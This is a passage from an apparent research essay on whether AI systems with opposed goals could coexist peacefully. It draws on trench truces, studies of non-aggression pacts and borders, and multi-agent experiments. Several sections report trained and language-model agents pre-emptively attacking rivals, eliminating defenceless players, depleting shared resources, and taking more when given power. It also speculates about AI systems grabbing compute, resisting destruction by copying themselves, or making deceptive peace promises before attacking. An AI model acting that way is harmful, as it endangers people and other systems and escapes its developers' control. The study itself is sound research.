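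The generals stood to gain from fighting because they were trying to win the war, and they ended most of the truces by ordering raids. Soldiers could easily obey orders to fire more without hurting anyone, but a raiding party had to return from the enemy trench with prisoners, or with casualties to show it had tried, and no battalion could fake either. Raids also came without warning, so the other side could not respond in a measured and predictable way. Axelrod argues that headquarters destroyed the system of truces this way without fully understanding it, although some sectors stayed quiet.

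The soldiers were not indifferent agents. They had much in common with the men opposite, shared little of their own generals' enthusiasm, and could want revenge when a friend died. But their position resembles that of an AI system working for a company or a government. Two systems might find it best to leave each other alone, but their operators might reward whichever one took customers or computing power from its rival. As in the trenches, the truce would be in most danger if the operators could measure results that the systems could not fake.

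### Whether non-aggression pacts prevent war

Most pairs of states at peace have never fought a trench war against each other, so statistical studies give a broader view of coexistence. In a non-aggression pact, states promise not to use force against each other but don't promise to help each other. Such a pact is the closest legal form to neutral coexistence.

Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme (2010), in *Contracting for Peace*, examined 75 pacts between states that were in a position to fight, such as neighbours. They found that the signatories were less likely to have armed conflicts, though the effect faded with time. They attribute the reduction to audience costs, the penalties a government faces for breaking a public promise. Voters may turn against it, and other governments may hesitate to deal with it again.

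Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007), in *Allying for Peace*, studied non-aggression promises in all kinds of alliance treaties from 1815 to 2001. They followed 3,695 periods of alliance between two states and recorded how long each lasted before the two states used force against each other, which happened 135 times. Their model estimates how each feature changes the hazard rate, meaning the risk of such a clash at a given moment if none has happened yet.

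| Feature | Change in the hazard rate |
|---|---|
| Each promise of non-aggression | −37% |
| All three such promises | −75% |
| Each step towards joint military organisation | −31% |
| Both states are democracies | −63% |
| A permanent arbitration commission | +269% |
| A shared border | +590% |

The three promises are not to use force against the ally, not to help its enemies and not to interfere in its domestic politics. Arbitration panels are associated with nearly four times the risk of fighting, probably because states set them up when they expect to quarrel, not because the panels cause fighting. The table's figures are therefore not proof of cause and effect.

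The same kind of selection could make promises of non-aggression look effective even if they do nothing. Suppose friendly pairs of states have a 1 per cent risk of conflict each year and tense pairs have a 5 per cent risk, whether or not they sign a pact. If 80 per cent of pairs with a pact are friendly, compared with 50 per cent of pairs without one, the average risk is 1.8 per cent with a pact and 3 per cent without, so the pact appears to cut conflict by 40 per cent. Long and colleagues ran a second model that accounts for how states choose their allies, and their main results held. But they acknowledge that it can't correct for the choice between an alliance with a non-aggression promise and one without.

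Lupu and Poast (2016), in *Team of former rivals*, instead treat the pact as a sign that peace has already arrived. They argue that governments which have ended a rivalry know the danger has passed, while outsiders learn this from the pact. They compared 137 pacts from 1900 to 2001 with 10,531 randomly chosen cases in which states signed no pact. Groups in which every pair of states had ended a rivalry in the previous ten years were about five times as likely to form a pact as groups in which no pair had.

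That ratio is large, but few pacts involved recent rivals. Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?* reports an average share of 0.037 among groups that signed and 0.007 among the rest. If every group had been a pair, only about five of the 137 pacts would have followed a recently ended rivalry, so something else must explain most pacts.

A follow-up study, *Aid for Non-aggression* (Williams, 2025), suggests that a non-aggression treaty is a weak signal by itself. It covers 30 countries that gave foreign aid between 1991 and 2014, and the countries that received it. Donors gave more to states with which they had a non-aggression treaty. Other countries then traded more with the partners, but only to the extent that aid accompanied the treaty. Outsiders seem to believe a treaty more readily when one party has spent money on the relationship.

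Studies of non-aggression pacts have variously found less conflict, no effect and more conflict. Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a pact. Only 29 of Lupu and Poast's 137 treaties have "non-aggression" in their names, and states signed 22 of those between 1925 and 1941. Many of the others are friendship treaties, in which newly independent countries set up diplomatic relations and agreed on trade or cultural exchanges. Mixing such different treaties could produce all three results.

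Treaties called non-aggression pacts have a bad record. The Soviet Union signed 12 of the 22 and Nazi Germany signed six, when both wanted to redraw Europe's borders. A government that is not yet ready for war can use a pact to reassure its neighbours and discourage them from combining against it. Poland signed one with the Soviet Union in 1932 and another with Germany in 1934. Its leader, Józef Piłsudski, compared this to sitting on two stools and said it couldn't last long. Germany and the Soviet Union both invaded Poland in September 1939. Estonia's pact with the Soviet Union was supposed to run until the end of 1945, but Soviet forces occupied the country in June 1940.

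Piłsudski had little faith in the non-aggression pacts, but Poland doubted that France would fight for it, and the pacts gave it time. They were examples of a pause before an attack, which the first section distinguished from neutral coexistence. A promise of non-aggression from an AI system that is about to become much stronger would deserve similar suspicion.

More detailed agreements may be better at keeping the peace. *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) argues that former enemies can help peace last after a war with measures that change their incentives, reduce uncertainty about intentions and manage accidents. A demilitarised zone can do all three. Unlike a promise alone, it makes an attack slower and easier to see coming.

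### Opposed preferences and settled borders

Researchers have long argued about why democracies rarely fight each other. Gartzke (1998), in *Kant We All Just Get Along?*, suggested that democracies have little to fight about. He measured how similar two states' preferences were by how often they voted the same way in the United Nations General Assembly from 1950 to 1985, and added this measure to standard statistical models of armed disputes. Similar preferences accounted for much of the peace between democracies. The finding also implies that states with dissimilar preferences are more likely to have disputes, which matters more for neutral coexistence.

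John Oneal and Bruce Russett replied that democracy itself causes states to vote alike. To test this, Gartzke's *Preferences and the Democratic Peace* (2000) isolated the part of voting similarity that democracy and the other usual factors could not predict. That part still predicted an absence of disputes, while democracy had an effect only in some versions of the model.

Both sides of this argument have since gained support. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* calculates that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain away the link between democracy and peace. A rival explanation is therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect. Measures of states' preferences have also improved. Simple agreement rates can change because the UN General Assembly votes on different questions, even if no government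 changes its mind. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* corrects for this by using the content of the agenda to place states from 1946 to 2012 on a single scale of attitudes towards the US-led order.

A government's vote on a resolution is still a poor guide to its terminal goals. Governments may vote against each other because they want incompatible things, because they dislike each other, or because an ally asked them to. So we can't infer from a link between voting and disputes how two agents with incompatible goals but no ill will would behave.

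Territory is a cleaner comparison, because neighbours can settle a border and still disagree about everything else. In *Bordering on Peace*, Douglas Gibler (2007) argued that stable borders produce both democracy and peace. A state that fears for its land keeps a large army and tends to centralise power. Gibler estimated border stability from features that make a border easier to settle, such as terrain, and found that democracy no longer had a clear effect on disputes once he accounted for that stability.

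Later work supports part of this. Neighbours that have settled their borders by formal agreement have fewer armed disputes and fewer wars, even after allowing for democracy. Whether democracy has a separate effect depends on how researchers measure it. Selection may also partly explain the finding, since states on good terms find borders easier to settle. But the finding fits the war between China and India, and it is encouraging for neutral coexistence, because agents can agree on a border without agreeing on anything else. For AI systems, it is harder to say what would count as a border in a shared network.

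### Whether ideology is itself a threat

Mark Haas argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005) that the distance between two governments' ideologies strongly affects how much they fear each other, whatever their relative power. He gives three reasons. Leaders worry that a rival's success will inspire revolutionaries at home. They assume that a government with opposite beliefs will eventually become an enemy, so they prepare for it. They also misread each other, because the same words and gestures mean different things to each side.

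In the 1930s, the German threat gave Britain and the Soviet Union reason to ally, but many British Conservatives distrusted the Soviet Union too much to want an alliance. In the late 1980s, American leaders came to see the Soviet Union as less dangerous as Gorbachev changed its political principles, even though it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. But the Soviet economy was also declining, so the change in American views may partly reflect the loss of Soviet power as well as the change in ideology.

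Those who think power matters more than ideology can point to partnerships between states with little in common. Republican France allied with tsarist Russia in the 1890s, the United States and Britain fought alongside Stalin, and Nixon went to Beijing in 1972. The Soviet Union and China, both communist, fought on their border in 1969. But most of the unlikely partners had a common enemy, which two isolated neighbours would not have. Arms alone also explain less than one might expect, since in 75 years of data higher military spending goes with only a small long-run fall in conflict, concentrated in wars inside countries.

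Both views are probably partly right. Ideology affects what leaders expect of each other, while power and territory determine what they could gain or lose by acting on those expectations.

Haas's reasons don't all apply equally well to AI systems. The cable-making system has no citizens whom a rival's successful tile industry might inspire to revolt, although the rival might be able to corrupt its software. Fear of an inevitable clash could be stronger than among states, because two systems that know their goals are incompatible can't hope for a change of government. Misreading could be less or more likely than among states, since systems built on similar models may understand each other well, while very different ones may have no common signals.

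History offers few examples of states with opposed aims but no hostility. The Army War College's *Strategic Rivalries* distinguishes states that pursue incompatible interests but remain open to a bargain from states that make weakening the other a priority. It calls the second kind of relationship strategic rivalry and attributes more than 80 per cent of wars from antiquity to the Cold War to rivalries. This might mean that incompatible interests are fairly safe when neither state wants to weaken the other. But researchers often identify rivals by their past disputes, and fighting causes hostility as well as resulting from it, so the figure can't show that states with opposed aims but no hostility would have stayed at peace.

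### How AI systems differ from states

States are hard to destroy. When a friend feared that war would ruin Britain, Adam Smith replied that there is "a great deal of ruin in a nation", and Jervis uses the remark to explain why international life is not more violent. A government can usually wait to see whether a threat is real. An AI system that a rival could disable in minutes would have much less time. But unlike a state, an AI system can be copied, and one with copies in many places might be even harder to destroy.

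States also grow slowly. An economy that expands by 7 per cent a year takes about ten years to double, so its neighbours can see the growth and have time to arm or find allies. An AI system could double its computing power in a month by gaining access to more chips, which is the kind of sudden shift that makes bargaining fail in Powell's model.

The nearest historical parallel is the start of the nuclear age. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic weapons, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too. A few officials and scientists argued for attacking first. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. Attacking was risky because the United States had few bombs in the early years and Soviet armies could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Many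 Americans also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. Fear of retaliation would also restrain an indifferent AI system if its rival could retaliate, but moral objections would restrain it only if its developers had given it some.

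## Experiments with trained agents in mixed-motive games

Unlike the Cold War blocs, trained agents can have opposed aims without any hostility. If an agent is rewarded only for the apples it picks, its training gives it no reason to care how many another agent picks. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from rewards while acting in the same environment. Experimenters can change how scarce the apples are, or how long an agent stays out of the game after being attacked, and see whether the agents learn to leave each other alone.

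### How agents learn beside each other

Each agent starts by acting more or less at random. After every action it observes its surroundings, may receive a reward, and adjusts a neural network to favour actions that led to more reward. In the method used in the earliest of these experiments, called Q-learning, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. If the action brings a reward r and leads to situation s′, the agent moves its estimate a small step towards

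r + δ × (the highest Q it estimates for any action in s′),

where δ is the discount factor, as before.

A lone agent in an unchanging environment can settle on one best policy (its rule for choosing actions). When two agents learn together, each is part of the other's environment, so the best policy for one changes as the other learns, which affects the equilibrium they reach. In the three-action game at t = 2.9, for example, mutual ignoring is an equilibrium, but a neighbour that has learned nothing yet picks each action a third of the time. Attacking that neighbour yields an average of (1 + 2.9 + 2.9)/3, or about 2.27, while ignoring and cooperating yield 2 each. Both agents therefore begin to attack more often, which makes attacking still more attractive by comparison, and they end up attacking each other. The same happens at any t between 2.5 and 3, so agents that start by acting at random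 would miss the peaceful equilibrium.

### Gathering

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two such learners in a small grid world called Gathering. A player earns 1 for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a set number of frames. Players can also fire a beam, which removes the other player for a set time after two hits. Removing a rival earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The paper classes players that don't fire as cooperators, but they just pick apples and take almost no notice of each other, which is the behavior called ignoring in the first section.

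The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long agents were removed from the game after being hit, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training. When the rate of fire changed with further training, it nearly always rose.

To see what game the agents were playing, the researchers matched policies learned when apples were plentiful against policies learned when they were scarce. Most of the pairings in which individual and joint interests conflicted were prisoner's dilemmas. An aggressive player gained by removing a peaceful one. Each of two aggressive players still did better than a peaceful player facing an aggressor, because they took turns removing each other and so each had some time alone with the apples.

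More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, attacked more, whereas patience helped to keep the peace in the repeated game of the first section. This is probably because an agent that attacks in Gathering has to stop picking apples and aim, and only gains from the attack later. Patient agents did stay peaceful when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, because a rival then didn't reduce how many they could collect.

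Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together. Larger networks led to more cooperation there, because hunting together was the harder skill. The standard network had only two layers of 32 units, so the trend can't be extended to advanced AI with any confidence. But the explanation doesn't depend on the size of the network. Two weak systems may leave each other alone because neither has learned to attack well, and they could start attacking as they improve.

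### Sharing a stock that can run out

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied twelve agents in a game where, unlike in Gathering, apples could stop growing back. An empty spot had a 10 per cent chance per step of regrowing its apple if more than four apples were nearby, a 1 per cent chance if one or two were nearby, and no chance if there were none. An agent hit by another agent's beam was removed from the game for 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

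For about the first 900 episodes, the agents learned to find apples and stopped using the beam, which seemed to bring them nothing. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From around episode 1,500 they learned to remove each other with the beam, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were picking at any moment. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

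Agents that never attack each other can therefore still ruin each other by depleting a shared resource. The cable-maker and the tile-maker could leave each other's walls and pipes intact and still pump the plain's groundwater dry. When agents share a resource like this, neutral coexistence requires them to divide it as well as refrain from attacks.

A division did emerge when only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out, and harvested its territory without exhausting it. It collected more apples than any of the others, which mostly depleted the rest of the map. But this border depended on the excluded agents being unable to retaliate.

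When all twelve agents had the beam, how evenly they shared the rewards depended on the walls. On maps divided into regions with a single entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. If one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. On maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

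Perolat and colleagues also estimated what an agent would gain by using or not using the beam. After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better by using it no matter how many others did, and the only equilibrium was for all twelve to use it. Total rewards would have been highest if five agents used it and seven did not. The equilibrium resembles the anarchy in Hirshleifer's model more than an armed peace, because the agents keep attacking each other and none is out of the game for long.

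### Territory that agents can claim, keep or destroy

The closest test of neutral coexistence with trained agents comes from Melting Pot, a suite of environments introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021). *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 environments, three of which are called Territory.

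In Territory, each player has its own colour and claims walls by painting them. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step until someone repaints it. A player can fling paint through a wall to claim the one behind it, which a neighbour on the far side might take as a mild provocation. Players can also fire a beam. Two hits permanently destroy a wall, while two hits on a player remove it for the rest of the episode and leave all its walls unclaimed. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), which used one of the Territory environments as a test, a single hit also freezes the victim for a while, so a player that is hit first may never get to fire back.

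These rules determine how tempting conquest is. Suppose two neighbours hold 20 dry walls each, with plenty of time left, and both have a discount factor of 0.99, as the agents in these studies did. Keeping the peace earns each agent 0.2 per step, or 20 in total after discounting. An agent that removes its neighbour at once and repaints the 20 walls gains another 20 × 0.99²⁵, or about 15.6, because the repainted walls take 25 steps to start yielding reward. If a failed attack means its own removal, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds 20/35.6, or about 56 per cent. In the 2021 version of the game, the delay was 100 steps, so the gain from conquest was only about 7.3 and attacking required a 73 per cent chance of success. Shortening the delay therefore made war much more attractive, although the agents' goals and weapons stayed the same.

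The three maps differ mainly in how obvious the borders are.

- **Rooms** starts nine players in separate rooms, which suggest a division that all of them could keep. A player can break through and invade, but the walls it destroys are lost to everyone.
- **Open** starts nine players close together, some distance from the walls, and some areas are richer than others.
- **Inside Out** starts five players around the edge of a maze that changes every episode. They move inwards, soon meet, and have to settle their borders quickly without being able to talk.

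In Rooms, one invasion can lead to others. An agent that leaves home to invade leaves its own walls unguarded, which gives its other neighbours a reason to move in, and they then expose their own rooms. The rooms provide a focal point, as described in the bargaining section, but a single agent that chooses to invade may be enough to end the peace.

The suite's main score, the average reward of the agents under test, is a poor measure of whether they coexisted peacefully. If nine players hold 20 walls each, their average reward is 0.2 per step. If one player eliminates the other eight and paints all 180 walls, it earns 1.8 per step and the average is still 0.2. Fighting lowers the score only by wasting time and ruining walls. To tell whether neutral coexistence emerged, researchers would also need to count the survivors and track the borders.

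### Meeting strangers

Melting Pot tests agents by placing them among players they never met in training. For Territory, Agapiou and colleagues describe what a capable agent should do in each case.

| Strangers in the game | What a capable agent should do |
|---|---|
| One aggressor among familiar neighbours | Defend its walls, or flee if there are free walls elsewhere |
| Only aggressors | Defend itself from every side |
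| One player that does nothing | Cope as others take over the idle player's share |
| Only players that do nothing | Claim a very large share |
| One tolerant player with a moderate territory | Tolerate it |
| Only tolerant players with moderate territories | Claim a large territory |

When the strangers on the Open map are idle, the designers consider it rational for an agent to remove every potential competitor at the start and then take everything. Conquering defenceless players therefore counts as success, much as an indifferent agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model strips a region that can't resist. An idle neighbour also endangers the others, because whoever takes over its walls may end up with more than it can defend, which tempts the next neighbour to invade.

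The aggressors received the ordinary reward for painted walls and no bonus for attacking. They became very aggressive because they trained alongside agents that did receive a bonus for firing, and they kept invading after the researchers moved them among new neighbours. In the terms of the first section, agents with w = 0 learned to attack by training with agents that valued attacking for its own sake. Developers who train a system among hostile opponents could produce a dangerous neighbour without rewarding hostility.

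Judging by the scores, training seems to prepare agents poorly for strangers. On Inside Out, a lone agent among four aggressors did no better than one moving at random, even when it had trained on exactly that situation. An agent moving at random also outscored some trained agents when all the strangers did nothing in Rooms, and when all the strangers were tolerant in Inside Out. These strangers were the easiest to live beside or exploit, so the failures may come from habits that made sense only with familiar partners.

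In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested trained agents on Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, and found that they often scored well with their training partners and poorly with others. The researchers also trained agents on the group's average reward instead of their own. In some games these agents learned only how to cooperate, because everyone they met in training cooperated, and strangers could then exploit them. A neutral agent that had met only peaceful neighbours might be just as unprepared for an attack.

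### Agents with different tastes

The players in Gathering and Territory all want the same kind of thing, although an apple or wall that serves one can't serve another. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, gave their agents different reward functions. Twenty-four agents shared a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. Each agent got a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents could replant unripe berries in a new colour, and could remove each other for 200 steps of an 8,000-step episode. The rate at which a colour ripened rose steeply with the number of plants of that colour, so every agent would eat the most berries if the whole field were one colour, but agents with different favourites would earn the most from different colours.

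| Field at the start of each episode | Agents' tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | Highest harvest |
| All yellow | Four equal groups | Highest harvest, with no replanting or attacks |
| Five colours equally | All prefer yellow | Lower harvest; yellow stalls at a share of about 58% |
| Five colours equally | Four equal groups | Lowest harvest, with more attacks and repeated replanting |

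The agents in the second and fourth rows had the same mix of tastes. When they started with a settled field, they left it and each other alone, even though three of the four groups would have preferred another colour. They fought when they had to create the arrangement themselves. So an inherited division could be valuable even to agents that would not have chosen it.

The stall at 58 per cent in the third row was a free-rider problem. All the agents wanted more yellow, but by then each did better by eating and leaving the planting to others.

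In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each group at first planted its own colour. The blue group then switched to red, the largest group's favourite, and the yellow group later did the same. Total planting fell as the agents stopped undoing each other's work. In other runs with four equal groups, making one colour brighter on the screen was enough for it to become dominant.

The agents settled on a colour more thoroughly when they could not attack. Walls that divided the field into quarters increased attacks, whereas a good border would reduce them. The walls restricted the agents' movement and left them less room to escape, but did not give any group its own share of the field.

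Köster and colleagues also derived when a lone dissenter would accept a field of one colour. Let v be the value of its favourite berry divided by the value of the common one, F the ripening rate for a given share of the field, and x the share it could replant. It gains nothing by dissenting as long as

v < [F(1) − F(1 − x)] / F(x).

If F rises with the cube of the share and the dissenter can replant a tenth of the field, the right-hand side is (1 − 0.729)/0.001 = 271. An agent that values its favourite berry twice as much as the common one is far below this limit, so it goes along with the majority. But if the common berry is worth nothing to the dissenter, v is infinite and the dissenter always replants.

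Agents with fully incompatible goals are in that last position. The blue group gave way because it could still eat red berries, but the cable-maker has no use for tiles. Stronger preferences also made a difference in the simulations. A group of eight could shift the field towards its favourite colour against a group of sixteen when the researchers greatly raised the smaller group's reward for that colour.

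Peaceful division was also unlikely in this game, because ripening depended on a colour's share of the whole field. The 2022 version in Melting Pot is less extreme, because ripening speed rises only in proportion to a colour's share. Eight of its agents prefer red and eight prefer green. Suppose they eat berries as soon as these ripen. If the field is all red, the green group gets berries worth 1 at full speed. If each group grows its own colour on half the field, the green group gets berries worth 2 at half speed, which gives it the same reward. If its favourite berries were worth 3, it would prefer the division. One or two numbers that the designer chose can therefore determine whether such agents merge their efforts or keep to separate plots.

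### Agents with different standards of fairness

Two sides may sincerely disagree about which way of dividing something is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when separately trained agents hold different standards of fairness. In their simplest game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. An agent that wants the largest total chooses B, because the total is 5 rather than 4. An agent that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible chooses S, because that player gets 2 rather than 1. When these two agents play each other, both get nothing, even though each follows a reasonable principle.

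A second game had the same problem in a grid world. The players could collect some coins only by acting together, which gave the highest total reward but favoured one player. Other coins belonged to a single player, so the less favoured player could take some of them to reduce the inequality. One standard was the total reward, and the other was the total reward minus a penalty for inequality. The table gives scores for each pairing, where 1 is the best result under at least one standard and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

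| First agent's standard | Second agent: total | Second agent: total less inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Total less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One mismatched pair scored 0.12, but the reverse mismatch scored 0.92. Each agent in the first pair probably held the standard that favoured itself, while each agent in the second held the one that favoured its partner. If so, different ideas of fairness are dangerous mainly when each agent's idea favours itself, as would probably happen if each developer chose its own system's standard.

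The agents also punished honest disagreement. They were designed to cooperate until they detected cheating and then to reduce the other agent's reward as far as possible. In the coin game, they sometimes treated a partner that was following a different standard as a cheat. This reproduces, on a small scale, Kokotajlo's example of two AGIs that each regard the other as a bully. Neutral neighbours don't need a joint project, but they too have to distinguish a neighbour that has a different idea of where the border lies from one that is invading.

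Agents that accepted either standard avoided the worst failures, scoring at least 0.69 with every partner. But a partner that accepted only one standard could exploit them, because they would end up following that standard. Each developer therefore has a reason to build agents that accept only one. By contrast, separately trained agents cooperated well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where only one way of cooperating stands out. Obvious borders should help neutral neighbours in the same way.

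### How much carries over to advanced AI

A reward is only a stand-in for a terminal goal. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, so it may produce habits rather than a desire for berries or walls. Köster and colleagues found evidence of such habits when they trained 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so that the most common taste varied. The agents didn't adapt from one episode to the next, although an agent that planned ahead could have looked for the majority and joined it at once. An advanced AI that planned might settle on a border much faster, or see sooner that it could win a war.

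The agents learned about war by fighting repeatedly. In Melting Pot, each agent trained for a billion steps, or a million episodes of 1,000 steps. A player eliminated in Territory returned in the next episode and could learn from its defeat to guard its walls. Two advanced systems that can destroy each other don't get this practice. They would have to foresee the consequences of an attack or learn them in simulation, and peace between them would depend on whether those predictions were right.

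Designers decide how much an agent loses by attacking, so the amount of fighting in these games is weak evidence of how much to expect between real systems. The direction of an effect is more informative when there is a clear reason for it. For example, any agent that wants a resource, not just a small network collecting apples, should be more tempted to attack when the resource is scarce or when an attack removes the victim for longer.

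The poor results with unfamiliar agents may be the most relevant to AI systems from different developers. Such systems would probably not have trained together, and each could have learned its own signals and its own standard for a fair border. A million episodes of peaceful coexistence between copies of one developer's agents would be weak evidence of how those agents would behave when they first met a competitor's system.

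## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to a program that describes a situation in words, prompts the model for an action, carries it out and describes the result. Because the model already has habits from its training on text, it can interact with an unfamiliar agent without a million practice episodes first. Experimenters either state its goal in a prompt, such as getting apples, instead of rewarding it for picking them, or describe the situation and give no goal.

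### Shared worlds with scarce resources

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt, share health points, reproduce, rob or fight. Each run started with eight agents, all running on GPT-5-mini and instructed to survive and reproduce. Two were "selfish" and cared about nobody else, making them the closest match in these experiments to indifferent agents. Of the other six, two cared about their relatives, two about anyone who cared about them in return, and two about everyone. The researchers counted the runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

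| Setting | Runs | Cares about everyone | Cares about those who reciprocate | Cares about relatives | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden from each other | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents lasted in only four of the 20 runs. Killings were rare, but when food was scarce, selfish agents attacked each other pre-emptively. They reasoned that another selfish agent was a deadly competitor because it would never help or share. Agents that cared only about relatives attacked selfish ones for similar reasons. Nobody had told any of these agents to want others to fail, so these are cases of indifferent agents attacking for safety.

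Hunting in the simulation also worked better in groups, so an agent that kept to itself gave up much of the available food. The poor record of selfish agents is therefore weak evidence about two makers that can each run their own operations without help. The sample is also very small. With four runs per setting, a type with an even chance of surviving would die out in all four about 6 per cent of the time.

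Attacks were much more common in the Survival Arena, which Pasichnyk built for *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) to study how models behave under pressure. Sixteen copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a grid, where they could gather food, trade, rest, train or attack. Each agent used some food every turn and died when it ran out. The prompt described the agent's state and options but gave no advice on strategy. An attack used a token and injured the victim, so its main benefit was to remove a competitor, as with the beam in Gathering.

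| Food used per agent each turn | Attacks | Trades | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 11 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (repeat) | 85 | 12 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk emphasises that trade peaked when scarcity was moderate. For neutral coexistence, it matters more that attacks outnumbered trades in all six runs. The number of attacks fell as food became scarcer, but mostly because the agents died sooner. Attacks made up about an eighth of all actions when agents used 2 units of food a turn, and just under a tenth when they used 7.

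One further run had no attacks. Food was easy to get, and agents of one type needed a partner of the other type to reproduce. This fits the idea that agents spare those they need, but Pasichnyk ran this version only once and changed the grid and several rules at the same time. The run also doesn't test neutral coexistence, in which neither side needs the other.

### Using up a common stock

Like the apple-pickers in the previous section, language-model agents might exhaust a shared stock without ever fighting. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested this with a lake full of fish. If R fish remain after a round's catch and the lake can hold K, the stock grows by

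r × R × (1 − R/K).

A half-full lake therefore regains 5 per cent of its capacity each round in the harsh version (r = 0.2) and 15 per cent in the rich one (r = 0.6). The agents didn't know this formula and had to learn from what happened. Altruistic agents began with a belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish agents with one such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Agents could punish each other at a loss to themselves, and they voted every round on a norm for the whole group. The researchers tested seven models, with ten runs per condition, and stopped each run when the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

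In the harsh lake, the mix of altruistic and selfish agents had no clear overall effect. Altruistic groups lasted longer when they ran on larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o), while groups running on smaller models collapsed early regardless of what they had been told to believe. In the rich lake, the choice of model explained about 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, while the mix of altruistic and selfish agents explained only 2 per cent. Some altruistic groups starved because they caught too little.

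Selfish groups did surprisingly well in one variant, where agents still voted on a norm but could not see how successful the others had been. They lasted 38 rounds on average, compared with 27 for all groups in that variant. This shows that agents that initially care only about their own catch can keep to a common limit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that information about others' success can make selfish groups less stable. The most successful agent may have just overfished, and agents that copy it would then overfish too.

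People who choose agents may copy success too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three group games. Half the prompts asked for a strategy with a collective attitude and half for a selfish one, and the models turned their 9,216 strategies into code. The agents couldn't communicate or tell each other apart. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy another user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. When the agents played in larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up poorer.

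In one of the games, each contributor's return shrinks as the group grows. A contributor gives up 1 unit, the game doubles it, and all n players share the result equally. The contributor gets back 2/n, which is half a unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Neutral neighbours have no common fund, but their users could create the same pressure against restraint. If restraint makes an agent earn less than a more aggressive product, users may replace it even though it would have kept the peace.

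### A commons with a king

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent more power than the others. Four copies of the same model shared a pool that began at $120. When all four had equal power, each could take up to $30 a round. Whatever they left then doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Each agent's payoff for the round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left. A "boss" had the same limit but chose after seeing what the other three had taken. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that remained. The prompts explained the rules and payoffs without encouraging either greed or cooperation.

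Borah tested eleven models, with five runs in each version. For six of these models, the table gives the average number of rounds, out of 12, that the pool lasted.

| Model | Equal power | One boss | One king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

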